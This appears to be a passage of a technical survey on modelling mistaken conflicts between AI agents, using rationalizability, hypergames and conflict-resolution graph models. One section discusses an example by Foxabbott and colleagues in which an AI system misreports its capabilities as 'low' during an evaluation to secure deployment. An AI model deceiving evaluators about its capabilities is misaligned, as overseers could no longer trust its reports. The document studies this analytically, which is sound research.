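Working out the consequences of these assumptions does not require going through the whole hierarchy. In each round, the builder removes every action that is not a best reply for a type, given its beliefs about the other's type and the actions that each of those types still has. The removals in one round may allow more in the next. For games with uncertain payoffs, Dekel and Siniscalchi call the result interim correlated rationalizability. In the pool, it takes four rounds:

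| Round | Type that can no longer share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grabbing | Grabbing pays more whatever the other does |
| 2 | Wary-1 | It gives 0.4 to facing a grabbing type, which will grab |
| 3 | Wary-2 | It gives 0.4 to facing a wary-1 agent, which will grab |
| 4 | Wary-3 | It gives 0.4 to facing a wary-2 agent, which will grab |

Even if every trusting agent shares, a wary agent can expect sharing with a probability of at most 0.6, which is below the 2/3 it needs to justify sharing. If some trusting agents might grab, the case for sharing is weaker still. Neither action is ruled out for trusting agents.

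Dekel and Siniscalchi report a theorem that justifies the procedure. The actions left at the end are those that an agent with the given belief hierarchy could choose if everyone is rational and there is common belief in rationality. The procedure always leaves the same actions for two types with the same hierarchy, so the builder's labels for the types don't affect the result.

When payoffs depend on an outside fact, the builder must decide whether a player may believe that the other's action is correlated with that fact in ways the model does not explain. In an example from Dekel and Siniscalchi, a player chooses between a safe action worth 1/4 and a risky action worth 1 if the other player goes left in state one or right in state two, and 0 otherwise. The two states are equally likely, and neither player has any information about them. If the other's move is independent of the state, the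 risky action has an expected payoff of 1/2, and the builder can eliminate the safe one. But the player may suspect that the other has a signal the model leaves out, and that it goes right in state one and left in state two. The risky action is then worth 0, so the builder cannot eliminate the safe one. Allowing such suspicions seems the better choice for agents whose data sources are poorly documented. The question does not arise in the pool, because each agent's payoff depends only on its own type and the two actions.

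### Mistakes about goals, beliefs and actions

When two wary agents meet, both grab and each gets 2, but the mistake that leads them to grab depends on their types. Two wary-1 agents misjudge each other's goals, because each assigns probability 0.4 to the other being a grabbing type when both want to share.

Two wary-2 agents are each certain, correctly, that the other wants to share. But each assigns probability 0.4 to the other being wary-1. B therefore expects A to grab with probability 0.4, out of fear that B is a grabbing type. Sharing is again worth 2.4 to B and grabbing is worth 2.6, so B grabs. This is a second-order error, because B is wrong about what A believes.

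Two wary-3 agents are right about each other's goals and about each other's beliefs about goals, but they are wrong at the third order. B assigns probability 0.4 to A being wary-2, and a wary-2 agent grabs because it thinks B may be afraid of it. The expected payoffs are still 2.4 and 2.6. Adding wary-4 and wary-5 agents would not weaken the effect. At each step, an agent that assigns probability 0.4 to facing a type that grabs will itself grab for certain, even if no agent in the pool is of that type.

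The chain breaks if the doubt at some step is smaller than 1/3. An agent that assigns probability 0.3 to facing a wary-1 agent, and expects everyone else to share, has an expected payoff of 2.8 from sharing and 2.7 from grabbing, so it shares. But doubts of different kinds add up. If the agent assigns 0.2 to facing a grabbing type and another 0.2 to facing a wary-1 agent, it expects grabbing with probability 0.4 and grabs, although neither doubt alone would be enough. In a larger population, fear of a few grabbing types can spread this way to many agents that would rather share.

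Removing every doubt about goals does not guarantee sharing. Two trusting agents have common belief that both want to share, but each agent's best reply is to do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is sharing or grabbing. An agent can justify expecting the other to grab by supposing that the other expects it to grab. Common belief in rationality permits either expectation, so the elimination could not narrow down what trusting agents do.

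Types must include beliefs about actions to distinguish these two cases. Dekel and Siniscalchi use types with beliefs about payoffs to state the game, and richer types with beliefs about payoffs and actions to analyse it. With the richer types, the trusting agents divide into hopeful and resigned ones. A hopeful agent is certain that the other is hopeful and will share, while a resigned agent is certain that the other is resigned and will grab. If a resigned agent meets a hopeful one, it grabs because it is wrong about what the other will do, although it knows what the other wants.

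When two resigned agents meet, each correctly predicts that the other will grab, and each gets 2 instead of 4. Their goals are compatible and they know it, so their clash comes from neither an actual conflict nor a mistaken belief in one.

| Agent that grabs | What it is wrong about | What would correct the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wary-1 | The other's goal | Learning that the other wants to share |
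| Wary-2 | The other's belief about its goal | Learning that the other does not take it for a grabbing type |
| Wary-3 | The other's belief about its beliefs | Learning that the other does not think it is afraid |
| Resigned, facing a hopeful agent | The other's action | Learning that the other will share |
| Resigned, facing a resigned agent | Nothing | No mistake to correct |

If two sharing types grab, an engineer therefore can't conclude that they have misjudged each other's goals. A wary-2 agent already believes that the other agent wants to share, so the message "I want to share" would not change its belief about the sender's goal.

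### How many levels an agent needs

No real machine reasons through infinitely many levels of belief. This limit matters less than it might, because a machine only has to store a finite table to represent a belief hierarchy, and predictions often need only a few levels of belief in rationality. A wary-1 agent grabs if it is rational and believes that the other is. To predict what a wary-2 agent does, we also need it to believe that the other believes it is rational, and a wary-3 agent needs one more level. If an agent cannot reason that far, the prediction becomes weaker. For example, a wary-2 agent that has no idea how a wary-1 agent reasons cannot rule out that the wary-1 agent will share, so either action could be a best reply.

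In *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, Shi and Naumov (2024) let the builder specify who believes whom to be rational. They draw this as a graph in which an arrow from agent a to agent b means that a believes b is rational and knows what b believes about everyone else's rationality. Common belief in rationality is the special case with arrows between all the agents. The graph can contain agents that exist only in another agent's mind, such as a version of b that a wrongly believes in.

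Shi and Naumov's main example is a guessing game. Each of three agents picks a whole number from 1 to 10, and the winner is the one closest to two thirds of the average of the other two numbers. Since that target is at most 6⅔, a rational agent never picks more than 7. If all three believe this of each other, the target is at most 4⅔ and nobody picks more than 5. Further rounds of this reasoning reduce the limit to 3, then 2, then 1. Shi and Naumov follow a standard procedure, citing a 2012 work by Andrés Perea.

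Now suppose c is a child whom a and b consider irrational. They have to allow for c picking 10, so they can rule out only numbers above 5. If c is actually rational and realises what they think, it can narrow its choice to numbers from 1 to 3. But if c wrongly assumes that all three consider each other rational, it picks 1. The rules and everyone's goals stay the same, and c's choice changes only because its beliefs about the others' beliefs change.

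These graphs can represent agents with limited reasoning, such as agents who each think everyone else reasons fewer steps than they do. Shi and Naumov also give an efficient algorithm for reducing any such graph to its smallest equivalent form. But an arrow is either present or absent, so a graph cannot represent A giving probability 0.7 to B being rational. A builder who needs such probabilities can use a type space that includes actions, where some types of B have actions that are not best replies to their beliefs.

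### What a common prior adds and excludes

Most research on games with incomplete information also assumes a common prior, a single probability distribution over all combinations of types. Each agent derives its beliefs by conditioning this distribution on its own type, so two agents can disagree only if they have different information.

A common prior also rules out certain bets. Suppose one agent assigns probability 0.4 to B being a grabbing type, another assigns 0.1, and this disagreement is common knowledge between them. Both would expect to gain from a bet priced at 0.25. Dekel and Siniscalchi note that, when the uncertainty is about outside facts such as payoffs, a common prior exists if and only if no such bet does.

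The type table for the pool shows how much this assumption excludes. A wary-1 A gives probability 0.6 to B being trusting, so a common prior under which A could be wary-1 would give some probability to A being wary-1 while B is trusting. A trusting B would then have to consider it possible that A is wary-1, but in the table a trusting B is certain that A is trusting. The same argument excludes the grabbing type and the other wary types, since all of them consider it possible that B is trusting. The only common prior that fits the table puts all the probability on two trusting agents, which removes every mistake from the model.

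Agents with a common prior can still be uncertain about each other's types. If 40 per cent of the agents that A meets are grabbing types, A is right to assign a probability of 0.4 to meeting one, even though its fear is unnecessary in the other 60 per cent of encounters. But a common prior rules out the case where A keeps assigning 0.4 to grabbing types while the other agents in the pool are certain that there are none. A model of mistaken conflict has to describe such persistent errors. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) also note, from earlier work, that belief systems with a common prior are a vanishingly small part of all possible ones.

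The builder can drop the assumption, and round-by-round elimination works just as well without it. But the types then no longer come from an agreed distribution, so the builder has to justify each agent's beliefs separately and cannot use the model to calculate how often clashes will happen overall.

Equilibrium predictions also become much weaker when the modeller may choose any types and any priors. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type's action is a best reply to the actions of the other agent's types. By Battigalli's theorem, the choices that can occur in equilibrium under this freedom are exactly those that survive elimination based on payoffs alone. In the pool, that elimination removes only sharing by a grabbing type. Equilibrium therefore does not predict what sharing types will do until the builder restricts their beliefs.

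Foxabbott and colleagues identify a further problem, using an example in which a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and both sides can see which it is. The system reports "high" or "low", and the human decides whether to deploy it. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not.

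The system, however, believes this is a test for dangerous capabilities, in which the human sees only the report and would lose 5 by deploying a highly capable system. Always reporting "low" makes sense in the game it believes it is playing, because the human would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying it, which is better than 0. In the real game, whenever the capability is high, the human notices that the report is false and refuses to deploy.

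A Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best reply to the other's, still exists in such a model under mild conditions. But it only requires each agent's strategy to be best according to that agent's own beliefs. Since the human assigns the imagined game probability 0, the equilibrium allows any human behaviour there, even random choices. The system believes that the imagined game is common knowledge, so it ought to expect the human to act sensibly in it, but the equilibrium does not require this.

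Foxabbott and colleagues solve the problem by limiting the depth of the beliefs. At the lowest level, an agent treats the others' behaviour as fixed and faces an ordinary decision problem. The modeller solves that first, then finds the best reply one level up, and continues until every agent in the real game has a strategy. The elimination in the pool proceeds similarly, from the grabbing type to the wary-3 agent.

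### Related models in artificial intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence have developed their own models of nested beliefs, which suit agents that act repeatedly or observe many variables. Some of these models extend the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes a single agent acting step by step in an environment it cannot fully see. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states of the environment and updates it after each observation. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also has beliefs about models of the other agents, and those models can include the other agents' own beliefs. In the processor pool, a wary-1 A could start with a probability of 0.4 that B is a grabbing type and revise it each time it sees B share or grab.

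Influence diagrams represent a decision as a graph, with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when making it. Multi-agent influence diagrams, or MAIDs, extend this to games. They can express the same games as a tree of moves, usually more compactly, but they assume that all agents have correct beliefs about the game and about each other. An extension called networks of influence diagrams added belief hierarchies but kept a common prior.

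Foxabbott and colleagues' incomplete-information MAIDs do not assume a common prior. The modeller specifies a set of diagrams and, for each one, the probabilities that every agent would assign to the diagrams in the set. Two diagrams are enough for the AI evaluation. In the true diagram, an arrow runs from the system's capability to the human's decision, because the human can see the capability. The system's diagram lacks that arrow. Foxabbott and colleagues distinguish their approach from interactive POMDPs on the grounds that it lets agents disagree about the structure of the game, including who observes what. Bennett's hypergames also allow such disagreement.

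## Giving each agent its own version of the game

A type space puts both agents' beliefs into one table. Bennett's hypergames instead give each agent its own perceived game, a complete game containing the players, actions and preferences as that agent sees them.

Suppose A and B both want to share the processor pool, but A takes B for a grabbing type. B sees two sharing types, which is correct. The builder writes down both games, with A's action and A's payoff first:

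| Outcome | A's perceived game | B's perceived game |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| GS | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| SG | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| GG | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The games differ in one number, B's payoff for grabbing while A shares. In *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, Sasaki and Kijima (2012) say that A misperceives B's actions or payoffs if they differ between A's game and B's own game. An agent can also leave another agent out of its game.

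This definition doesn't refer to a true game, so it assumes that each agent is right about itself. A scheduler with an outdated list of its own permissions would break that assumption. Aljefri's *Incorporating Misperception into the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* allows for agents that misperceive themselves. A builder who wants to tell mistaken conflicts from actual ones should therefore write down the facts as a further game and run the three-condition test on that game.

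### Three levels of awareness

In a first-level hypergame, no agent notices the mismatch because each believes that its own perceived game is common knowledge. A therefore thinks that B is a grabbing type and that B knows that A knows this.

In a second-level hypergame, at least one agent knows that another sees a different game. Suppose B learns that A mistakes it for a grabbing type. B can then work out that A will grab, so B grabs too rather than sharing, and gets 2 instead of 0.

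A third-level hypergame adds beliefs about that awareness. Suppose A has learned that B wants to share, but believes that B still expects to be mistaken for a grabbing type. A then expects B to grab in self-defence, so A grabs. Both agents now know that both want to share, but they still fight over the pool. The wary-3 agents grabbed for the same reason, although they gave a probability of 0.4 to the other agent expecting to be mistaken for a grabbing type, while A is certain that B expects this.

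The number of games grows quickly. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses a scheme from Wang, Hipel and Fraser in which a level-L hypergame with n agents can contain n^L perceived games, or 1,000 for ten agents at level three. The survey stops at level three, partly because people seldom reason more deeply than that. That finding is about people, so the limit for machines would need to be checked separately.

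### An option that one side did not see

Agents can also disagree about which actions exist. In 1979, Bennett and Malcolm Dando studied the best-known case, the fall of France. The main German armoured attack in May 1940 came through the Ardennes, wooded hills that French commanders considered unsuitable for such an attack. France had fortified its border with Germany and sent its mobile forces into Belgium, where it expected the main attack.

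In a hypergame of these events, Germany's perceived game includes the Ardennes attack, but France's does not. The French deployment is a sensible reply to the attacks in France's game. The French could not have discovered the danger by recalculating their best deployment within that game, however carefully they did it. Bennett called the result of such a gap "strategic surprise".

According to *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015), early users of hypergames studied past military conflicts because misperceptions are common in them and the outcome is already known. Knowing the outcome also makes the analysis easier than forecasting, because an analyst can choose perceived games that make the actual decisions look rational. So although the French case illustrates a missing option well, it is weak evidence that hypergames can predict surprises.

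### Strong and weak equilibrium

To predict behaviour from a hypergame, the builder can start with the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of each perceived game. A's game has one equilibrium, GG, because grabbing is B's dominant action there and A's best reply is to grab too. B's game has two, SS and GG.

A strong hypergame equilibrium is an outcome that is an equilibrium in every perceived game. In the pool, only GG qualifies. A weak hypergame equilibrium only requires each agent's action to be part of some equilibrium of that agent's own game. Under this definition, A must grab, but B may share or grab, so both GS and GG qualify. The usual names are easy to confuse, since Trencsenyi and colleagues call the strong concept "Hypergame Nash Equilibrium" and Sasaki and Kijima call the weak one "hyper Nash equilibrium".

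The weak concept suits a first encounter, in which each agent acts on its own version of the game. It allows A to grab while B shares, which gives A 3 and B nothing. The strong concept excludes this outcome because in B's game A has no reason to grab from a sharer. It selects outcomes that every agent can make sense of, and repeated play might settle on one of these. A builder who used the strong concept to predict a first encounter would miss the outcome in which A's mistake harms B most.

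A strong equilibrium may also fail to exist. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* gives an example with two parties and two states of a conflict. Each party believes that only it can change the state, but one prefers the first state and the other prefers the second. The game each party perceives has a stable state, but it is a different state in each game.

Sasaki and Kijima also consider a best response equilibrium, in which each agent's action is the best reply, by its own payoffs, to what the other agent actually does. In the pool, the equilibria are SS and GG. This concept predicts poorly here because A expects B to grab and so has no reason to share. As long as agents know their own payoffs and disagree only about each other's, their misperceptions don't affect which outcomes are equilibria.

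### Sasaki's alternative

Both the strong and the weak concept assume that agents choose equilibrium actions. Sasaki (2014), in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames*, objects that nothing guarantees this, because common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality implies only that they choose rationalizable actions. These are the actions that survive round-by-round elimination. Sasaki also sees no good reason to stop at a fixed level of perception, because B's choice depends on what B expects A to do, which depends on how B thinks A sees the game, and so on.

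Sasaki therefore calls an action subjectively rationalizable if it is a best reply, in the agent's perceived game, to actions that the agent thinks the others could justify in the same way from their own points of view. The definition refers to infinitely many points of view, but it becomes simpler if an agent believes that its perceived game is common knowledge, a condition Sasaki calls inside common knowledge. The agent's subjectively rationalizable actions are then the rationalizable actions of that game. Both agents in the first-level pool meet this condition. Grabbing is the only subjectively rationalizable action for A, while both actions are subjectively rationalizable for B, so this matches the weak equilibrium's prediction.

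The two predictions can differ in larger games. In Sasaki's example, one agent picks a row and the other a column. The row agent believes that the column agent sees the following game and takes it to be common knowledge:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium is c with z, because in each of the four top-left cells one agent would rather switch. Equilibrium analysis therefore predicts that the row agent will expect z and choose c. But the column agent could also justify x by expecting b, or y by expecting a. In the row agent's view of the game, b gives it a payoff of 3 against either x or y, so b is also subjectively rationalizable.

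Sasaki then supposes that the column agent really sees a smaller game, without c or z, in which y is always best. Against y, the row agent would get 3 from b but 0 from c, the action the equilibrium analysis predicts. Sasaki's more cautious approach gives vaguer forecasts, and in some games it rules out nothing because every action is rationalizable.

### Rewriting a hypergame with types

Sasaki and Kijima show that a builder can turn any first-level hypergame into a Bayesian game, the kind of model based on Harsanyi's types. The translation follows an argument of Harsanyi's and works in three steps:

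1. If someone leaves an agent out of its perceived game, add that agent with a single action, "non-participation".
2. If someone leaves out an action, add the action with a payoff so low that the agent who owns it would never choose it.
3. The perceived games now differ only in payoffs. Create one type of each agent for each perceived game, and make every type certain that the other agents' types come from the same game.

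The hypergame of the processor pool needs only the last step, which produces four types:

| Type | Perceived game it comes from | Payoffs | Certain that the other agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A's | Sharing | B1 |
| B1 | A's | Grabbing | A1 |
| A2 | B's | Sharing | B2 |
| B2 | B's | Sharing | A2 |

A1 and B2 actually meet, although each is certain that this meeting is impossible. A common prior could produce these beliefs, but only by giving probability 0 to the pair that meets.

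In a Bayesian equilibrium, A1 and B1 grab, while A2 and B2 either both share or both grab. So A1 grabs and B2 may do either, which gives the two weak hypergame equilibria again. Sasaki and Kijima prove that this match holds in general. If the builder instead calculates the equilibrium from the actual probabilities of the types meeting, the result matches the best response equilibria. *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2016) extends the comparison to hypergames with several levels of perception.

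These results suggest that hypergames are only a convenient notation for some Bayesian games. One reply is Bennett's argument, reported in Brumley's *HYPANT* (2003), that people in real conflicts don't form probability distributions over their opponents' preferences, so a model that has them do so is wrong. This is a weak objection to the translation, which uses only the probabilities 0 and 1. It also applies less to machines, since many programs do calculate with probabilities.

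Sasaki's stronger objection is that the translation requires agents to be aware of every relevant possibility, because all the types in a standard Bayesian game are common knowledge. In the translated game, France is aware of the Ardennes attack and assigns Germany an extremely low payoff for it, whereas in the hypergame France has never considered the attack. The translation also has to assign France an arbitrary payoff for being attacked there, because France never formed a view about that outcome.

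One can answer that the type table belongs to the modeller, and that an agent need not have thought of a type to which it gives probability 0. This answer seems good enough for predicting a single encounter, because the translation leaves the predictions unchanged. But once agents learn, communicate or plan for surprises, it matters whether an agent has thought of a possibility at all. Sasaki and Kijima recommend choosing between hypergames and Bayesian games by the purpose of the analysis, and do not conclude that Bayesian games make hypergames redundant.

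### When an option is absent

An agent is unaware of an option if the option does not appear in its model. *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* distinguishes this from ordinary incomplete information because an unaware agent may be unable even to conceive of part of the game. An unaware agent cannot consider whether to monitor for the option or prepare a response, as it could if it gave the option a probability of 0.01.

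On observing the option, an agent that thought it unlikely can revise a probability, but an unaware agent has to add an action to its model and work out payoffs for outcomes it had never considered. In Sasaki's example, the column agent would not discover c until the row agent chose it.

An agent that is right about another's goal can still believe in a conflict that doesn't exist if it is unaware of some of the other's possible actions. Suppose A's job is using the whole pool and would miss its deadline if it had to start again. B needs the whole pool for the next hour. A can pause its job for that hour and still finish on time, so their goals are compatible. But if B is unaware that jobs can pause, it thinks A must either keep running or lose its work, and concludes that their goals conflict. B is already right about A's goal, so more information about it would not help, but a list of A's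 actions would.

### Conflicts as states and moves

In the games so far, the agents choose once, at the same time. In the graph model for conflict resolution, the parties instead take turns changing a situation they can all see. A state records which options each party has chosen, and a move changes one party's choices. Each party ranks the states, and the model needs only these rankings, not numerical payoffs.

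The analyst then asks which states are stable, meaning that no party has good reason to leave them. Three of the standard tests differ in how far a party looks ahead:

- A state is Nash stable for a party if the party has no move to a state it prefers.
- It is general metarational if, after every such move, the others could respond in a way that leaves the party no better off than before.
- It is sequentially stable if the others could do this using only moves that they themselves would want to make.

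The tests give different results when two agents of the grabbing type are both sharing. A could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by grabbing, so the state is not Nash stable. But B could then raise its own payoff from 0 to 2 by grabbing too, which would leave A with 2, less than its original 4. The same holds with the roles reversed, so mutual sharing passes the other two tests, although both agents would grab in a single simultaneous choice. This reasoning holds only if each agent can observe a grab and respond before the other has finished its jobs.

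Each agent can have its own view of which moves are available. Suppose A understands B's goal but wrongly believes that B cannot change a reservation after submitting it. A's model then omits B's response, so A sees no reason not to grab. When B responds, both end up with 2.

Researchers have combined the graph model with hypergames in several ways. Aljefri collects every option that any party perceives into one universal set and uses it to build a universal set of states. An analyst can then see which states all parties recognise and which exist only in somebody's misperception. Aljefri uses this method to model the 1956 Suez crisis and the 2011 dispute between Sudan and South Sudan over oil exports as first-level hypergames. The dispute over Ethiopia's dam on the Nile needs a second-level hypergame, because at least one party was aware of another's misperception.

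### Missing and contradictory evidence

In these models, an agent sees a move as either available or not, so they can't represent an agent that is unsure. Kato (2026), in *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, records separately whether an agent has evidence that an option is available and whether it has evidence that the option is unavailable. This gives four values: yes, no, no evidence, and contradictory evidence.

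Suppose A wants to know whether B can change its reservation. If A has no documentation for B's software, it has no evidence. If the manual describes the feature but a test of it failed, A has contradictory evidence. A probability of 0.5 could describe both situations, but in the first A needs to find a source, while in the second it needs to find out which of its sources is wrong.

To act, A still has to treat the option as available or unavailable. Kato shows that there are exactly four rules for doing this that leave a clear yes and a clear no unchanged:

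| Rule for treating an option as available | No evidence | Contradictory evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any evidence for it is enough | Unavailable | Available |
| Any evidence against it rules it out | Available | Unavailable |
| Only undisputed evidence for it is enough | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Only undisputed evidence against it rules it out | Available | Available |

The choice of rule can determine whether A grabs. When the evidence about B's ability to respond is contradictory, the rule in the top row keeps B's response in A's model, which gives A a reason to keep sharing, while the rule below it removes the response. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* recommends repeating the analysis under all four rules and treating a result as robust only if it holds under each.

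A builder should check how the framework combines uncertain values. If B's response needs two options, and A has no evidence about one and contradictory evidence about the other, the combined value is a definite "no". This is because the response has evidence for it only if both options do, while evidence against either option counts against the response. A therefore treats the response as certainly unavailable, although it is uncertain about both options.

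Kato also separates capability assessments, which concern whether an option is available, from intention assessments, which concern whether the other party would benefit from a move. If A doubts that B can respond to a grab, mutual sharing may fail both forward-looking tests, general metarationality and sequential stability. If A knows that B can respond but doubts that B would want to, sharing is still general metarational but may no longer be sequentially stable, because evidence about intentions affects only sequential stability.

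Kato's historical example is the 1995 negotiation that merged two competing DVD formats. A working group of computer companies could have punished the rival camps at every stage, so testing only whether it could do so gives the same result each time. Sequential stability distinguishes the stages because it depends on whether the group would have wanted to punish them.

The framework also covers announcements and other actions that change only beliefs, which matter when choosing a remedy. But it assumes that evidence never disappears, so once A has evidence both for and against an option, nothing can resolve the contradiction. That assumption is too strict for a scheduler that can trace one of the two claims to a faulty log and delete it.

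### How researchers have used hypergames

Trencsenyi and colleagues started from 380 search results for "hypergame theory" and kept 49 studies in which the hypergame influences what an agent does. They excluded 74 otherwise relevant studies in which only an outside analyst used the model. Thirty-three of the 49 studies involve repeated interaction, and the other 16 involve a single encounter. Cybersecurity is the largest field, and much of the work there concerns defenders who deceive attackers, for example with decoy computers. Researchers have much less experience with agents that misread each other by accident, which is the case that matters most for the processor pool.

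Practical use is also limited. Of the 49 studies, the survey classes 15 as practical, meaning that the researchers tested a deployable system in realistic conditions, 12 as experimental and 22 as theoretical. Nine of the practical studies use simplified hypergames, such as perceived games without the full hierarchy of levels. Only three of the 49 explain how their agents are built. Trencsenyi and colleagues also found no general language in which agents could store hypergames and reason about them. Brumley's HYPANT has a language for describing hypergames, but its payoffs are fixed and the agents' beliefs cannot change during play.

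Eleven studies use a different version, the hypergame normal form, which Russell Vane developed for military planning. It describes the beliefs of one player, who assigns a probability to each way the opponent might see the game. Vane also added a number g, between 0 and 1, to represent the player's fear of being outguessed. The value of a plan is (1 − g) times its expected payoff plus g times its worst-case payoff.

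In the pool, suppose a sharing type assigns probability 0.2 to the other agent grabbing. Sharing has an expected payoff of 3.2 and a worst case of 0, while grabbing has an expected payoff of 2.8 and a worst case of 2. The agent shares when g is 0, but grabbing has the higher value once g exceeds 1/6. This version can represent degrees of doubt, but the builder has to justify g as well as the probabilities. An agent with a high g will start fights that its own estimate of the other agent does not justify.

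### Choosing a representation

The choice depends mainly on the kind of error the builder expects.

| What the builder has to represent | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings that leave several situations open, and goals about the whole course of events | Possible worlds |
| Doubts whose size affects the decision, or long chains of beliefs about beliefs | Types |
| Agents that leave out players or actions, or whose designers gave them different models | Hypergame |
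| Parties that observe each other's moves and respond, with preferences known only as rankings | Graph model with perceived moves |
| Missing or contradictory evidence about what others can do | Four-valued graph model |

The models overlap, so a builder does not have to choose one at the start. A first-level hypergame is often the easiest to write, because each agent's designers can supply its perceived game without knowing anything about the other agents. It is also easy to inspect, because every misperception appears as a difference between two games. A builder who cannot obtain the perceived games directly may have to infer them from observed play.

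A basic hypergame is the wrong choice when the decision depends on how strong a doubt is, because the builder has to reduce the doubt to a yes or no. For a wary-1 agent, the builder might record that the agent expects a sharing type, since that is more likely. The perceived game would then contain two sharing types, and the model would allow the agent to share. If the model uses types instead, the builder can see that the doubt is large enough to make the agent grab.

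## Testing whether an agent believes it is in conflict

Once a builder has written down an agent's beliefs, a second test can show whether the agent believes it is in conflict. Damm and colleagues developed one for their highway case, in which car A is heading for an obstacle and its radar and lidar disagree on whether car B, coming up in the next lane, is fast or slow. The test represents A's beliefs as possible worlds, so the first step is to turn the contradictory readings into worlds.

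### Sorting contradictory evidence

A cannot accept both readings, because B cannot be both fast and slow. If A did, no possible worlds would remain, and every plan would trivially win in all of them.

Instead, A sorts its evidence into maximal consistent sets. A set is consistent if everything in it can be true together, and maximal if adding any other piece of evidence would make it contradictory. Suppose A also has a map that shows two lanes and a camera that places B in the left one. A then has two maximal consistent sets. Both contain the map and the camera image, but one contains the radar reading and the other contains the lidar reading. Each set stands for all the worlds in which its contents are true. B is in the left lane in all of these worlds, so A believes that B is there, but A believes neither that B is fast nor that B is slow.

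*Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), the longer technical report on the same work, gives each car a lane, a position and one of three speeds. A world includes a past and possible futures as well as the present. If car B is fast now, for example, it may have been fast all along or may have just accelerated. Car A considers a world possible if some consistent set of evidence supports it and it obeys A's general rules, such as the laws of physics. A can also rule out worlds using its beliefs about goals. If A believes that B wants to avoid collisions, it dismisses worlds in which B deliberately drives into A.

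Under this standard, a false world can easily remain under consideration. If nineteen sensors measure B as fast and one faulty sensor measures it as slow, A still has to consider worlds where B is slow. A can dismiss those worlds if it trusts some sources more than others, but the method has no probabilities for weighing nineteen readings against one.

### Recording the sources of a belief

A justification graph records which sources support which beliefs. Its lowest nodes are the individual sources, which Damm and colleagues call belief atoms. A source can be a sensor, a built-in rule or a goal, and A has to accept or reject its information as a whole. Higher nodes combine sources. Each has arrows to its components and inherits all their information. On the highway, one higher node has arrows to the radar, the map and the camera, and another to the lidar, the map and the camera. No node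 may combine the radar with the lidar, because they contradict each other and each node's information has to be consistent.

Every node also contains all the logical consequences of its information. Suppose the radar measures B as fast, and a built-in rule is that a fast car passes within two steps. The node that combines them contains the belief that B will pass within two steps, and the graph shows that this belief depends on the radar and the rule. Damm and colleagues consider the assumption indispensable because they aim to reveal conflicts, although no real program draws every consequence of what it has stored.

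These graphs are adapted from justification logic, in which a label can record each step of a proof. The graphs' labels record only the outside sources, since a list of logical axioms would not help anyone find the cause of a conflict.

### The definition of a believed conflict

A believes it is in a possible conflict with B if none of A's best plans works against everything B might do to pursue B's own goals. To define this exactly, let W be the set of worlds A considers possible, and let (α, β) be a joint strategy in which A follows α and B follows β. ΦA is one of A's best goal sets, meaning that no goal set A could secure in all of W with B's help has a higher weight. ΦB is a goal set that A believes is the best B could secure in a particular world with A's help.

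A believes it is in a possible conflict if, for every joint strategy (α, β′) that secures some ΦA in all of W, there are a world w in W and a joint strategy (α′, β) such that:

1. (α′, β) secures ΦB in w, and
2. (α, β) does not secure ΦA and ΦB together in w.

The prime marks the behaviour each car's plan relies on from the other car. A's plan α relies on B following β′, and B's plan β relies on A following α′. Neither car can count on the other to do this, so the definition depends on what happens when A follows α and B follows β.

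The weights determine what A would give up first. In one of the technical report's examples, A wants to avoid collisions, change lane within five steps, pull out ahead of B if B is slow, and wait if B is fast. Achieving all four goals has a weight of 6, and avoiding collisions alone has a weight of 1. Any set of goals without collision avoidance has a weight of 0, so A would never give up avoiding collisions in order to change lane.

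In this definition, A expects B to pursue its own goals rather than to help or oppose A. Damm and colleagues illustrate this with two cars driving side by side. If both want to avoid collisions, A has no reason to expect B to swerve into it. But if a broken-down car blocks B's lane and B cannot avoid a collision, B has no achievable goal that A can use to predict its behaviour. A then has to allow for any behaviour, so it believes it is in a possible conflict.

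A builder needs to be careful with strategies that respond to the other car, because Condition 1 only requires β to work when A follows α′. β could therefore make B keep its speed if A stays in lane but brake unreasonably hard if A pulls out. Reactions like this could defeat almost any plan of A's. The builder can prevent such reactions by allowing only those that serve B's goals, as the technical report does when it rules out B driving into A.

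### The procedure

The definition translates into a search:

1. Sort the evidence to obtain the worlds A considers possible.
2. Find the best goal sets that A could secure in all these worlds if B helped.
3. List every joint strategy that secures one of them.
4. For each world, list the strategies B might follow to reach what A believes to be B's best goals there.
5. Combine A's part of each strategy from step 3 with each of B's strategies from step 4. If some combination fails to meet both cars' goals, discard A's strategy and record the reasons.
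6. If no strategy remains, A believes it is in a possible conflict. Otherwise, A can follow any strategy that remains.

If A finds a conflict, the program goes on to look for a way to resolve it, starting with an exchange of observations.

Suppose B has drawn level with A, and the obstacle is four cells ahead in A's lane. A moves one cell per step. It wants to avoid a collision, keep its speed and be in the left lane by step 3. B wants to avoid a collision, stay in the left lane and keep its speed, which is two cells per step if it is fast and one if it is slow. Each car follows a fixed plan.

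| Step | A's position | B's position if fast | B's position if slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

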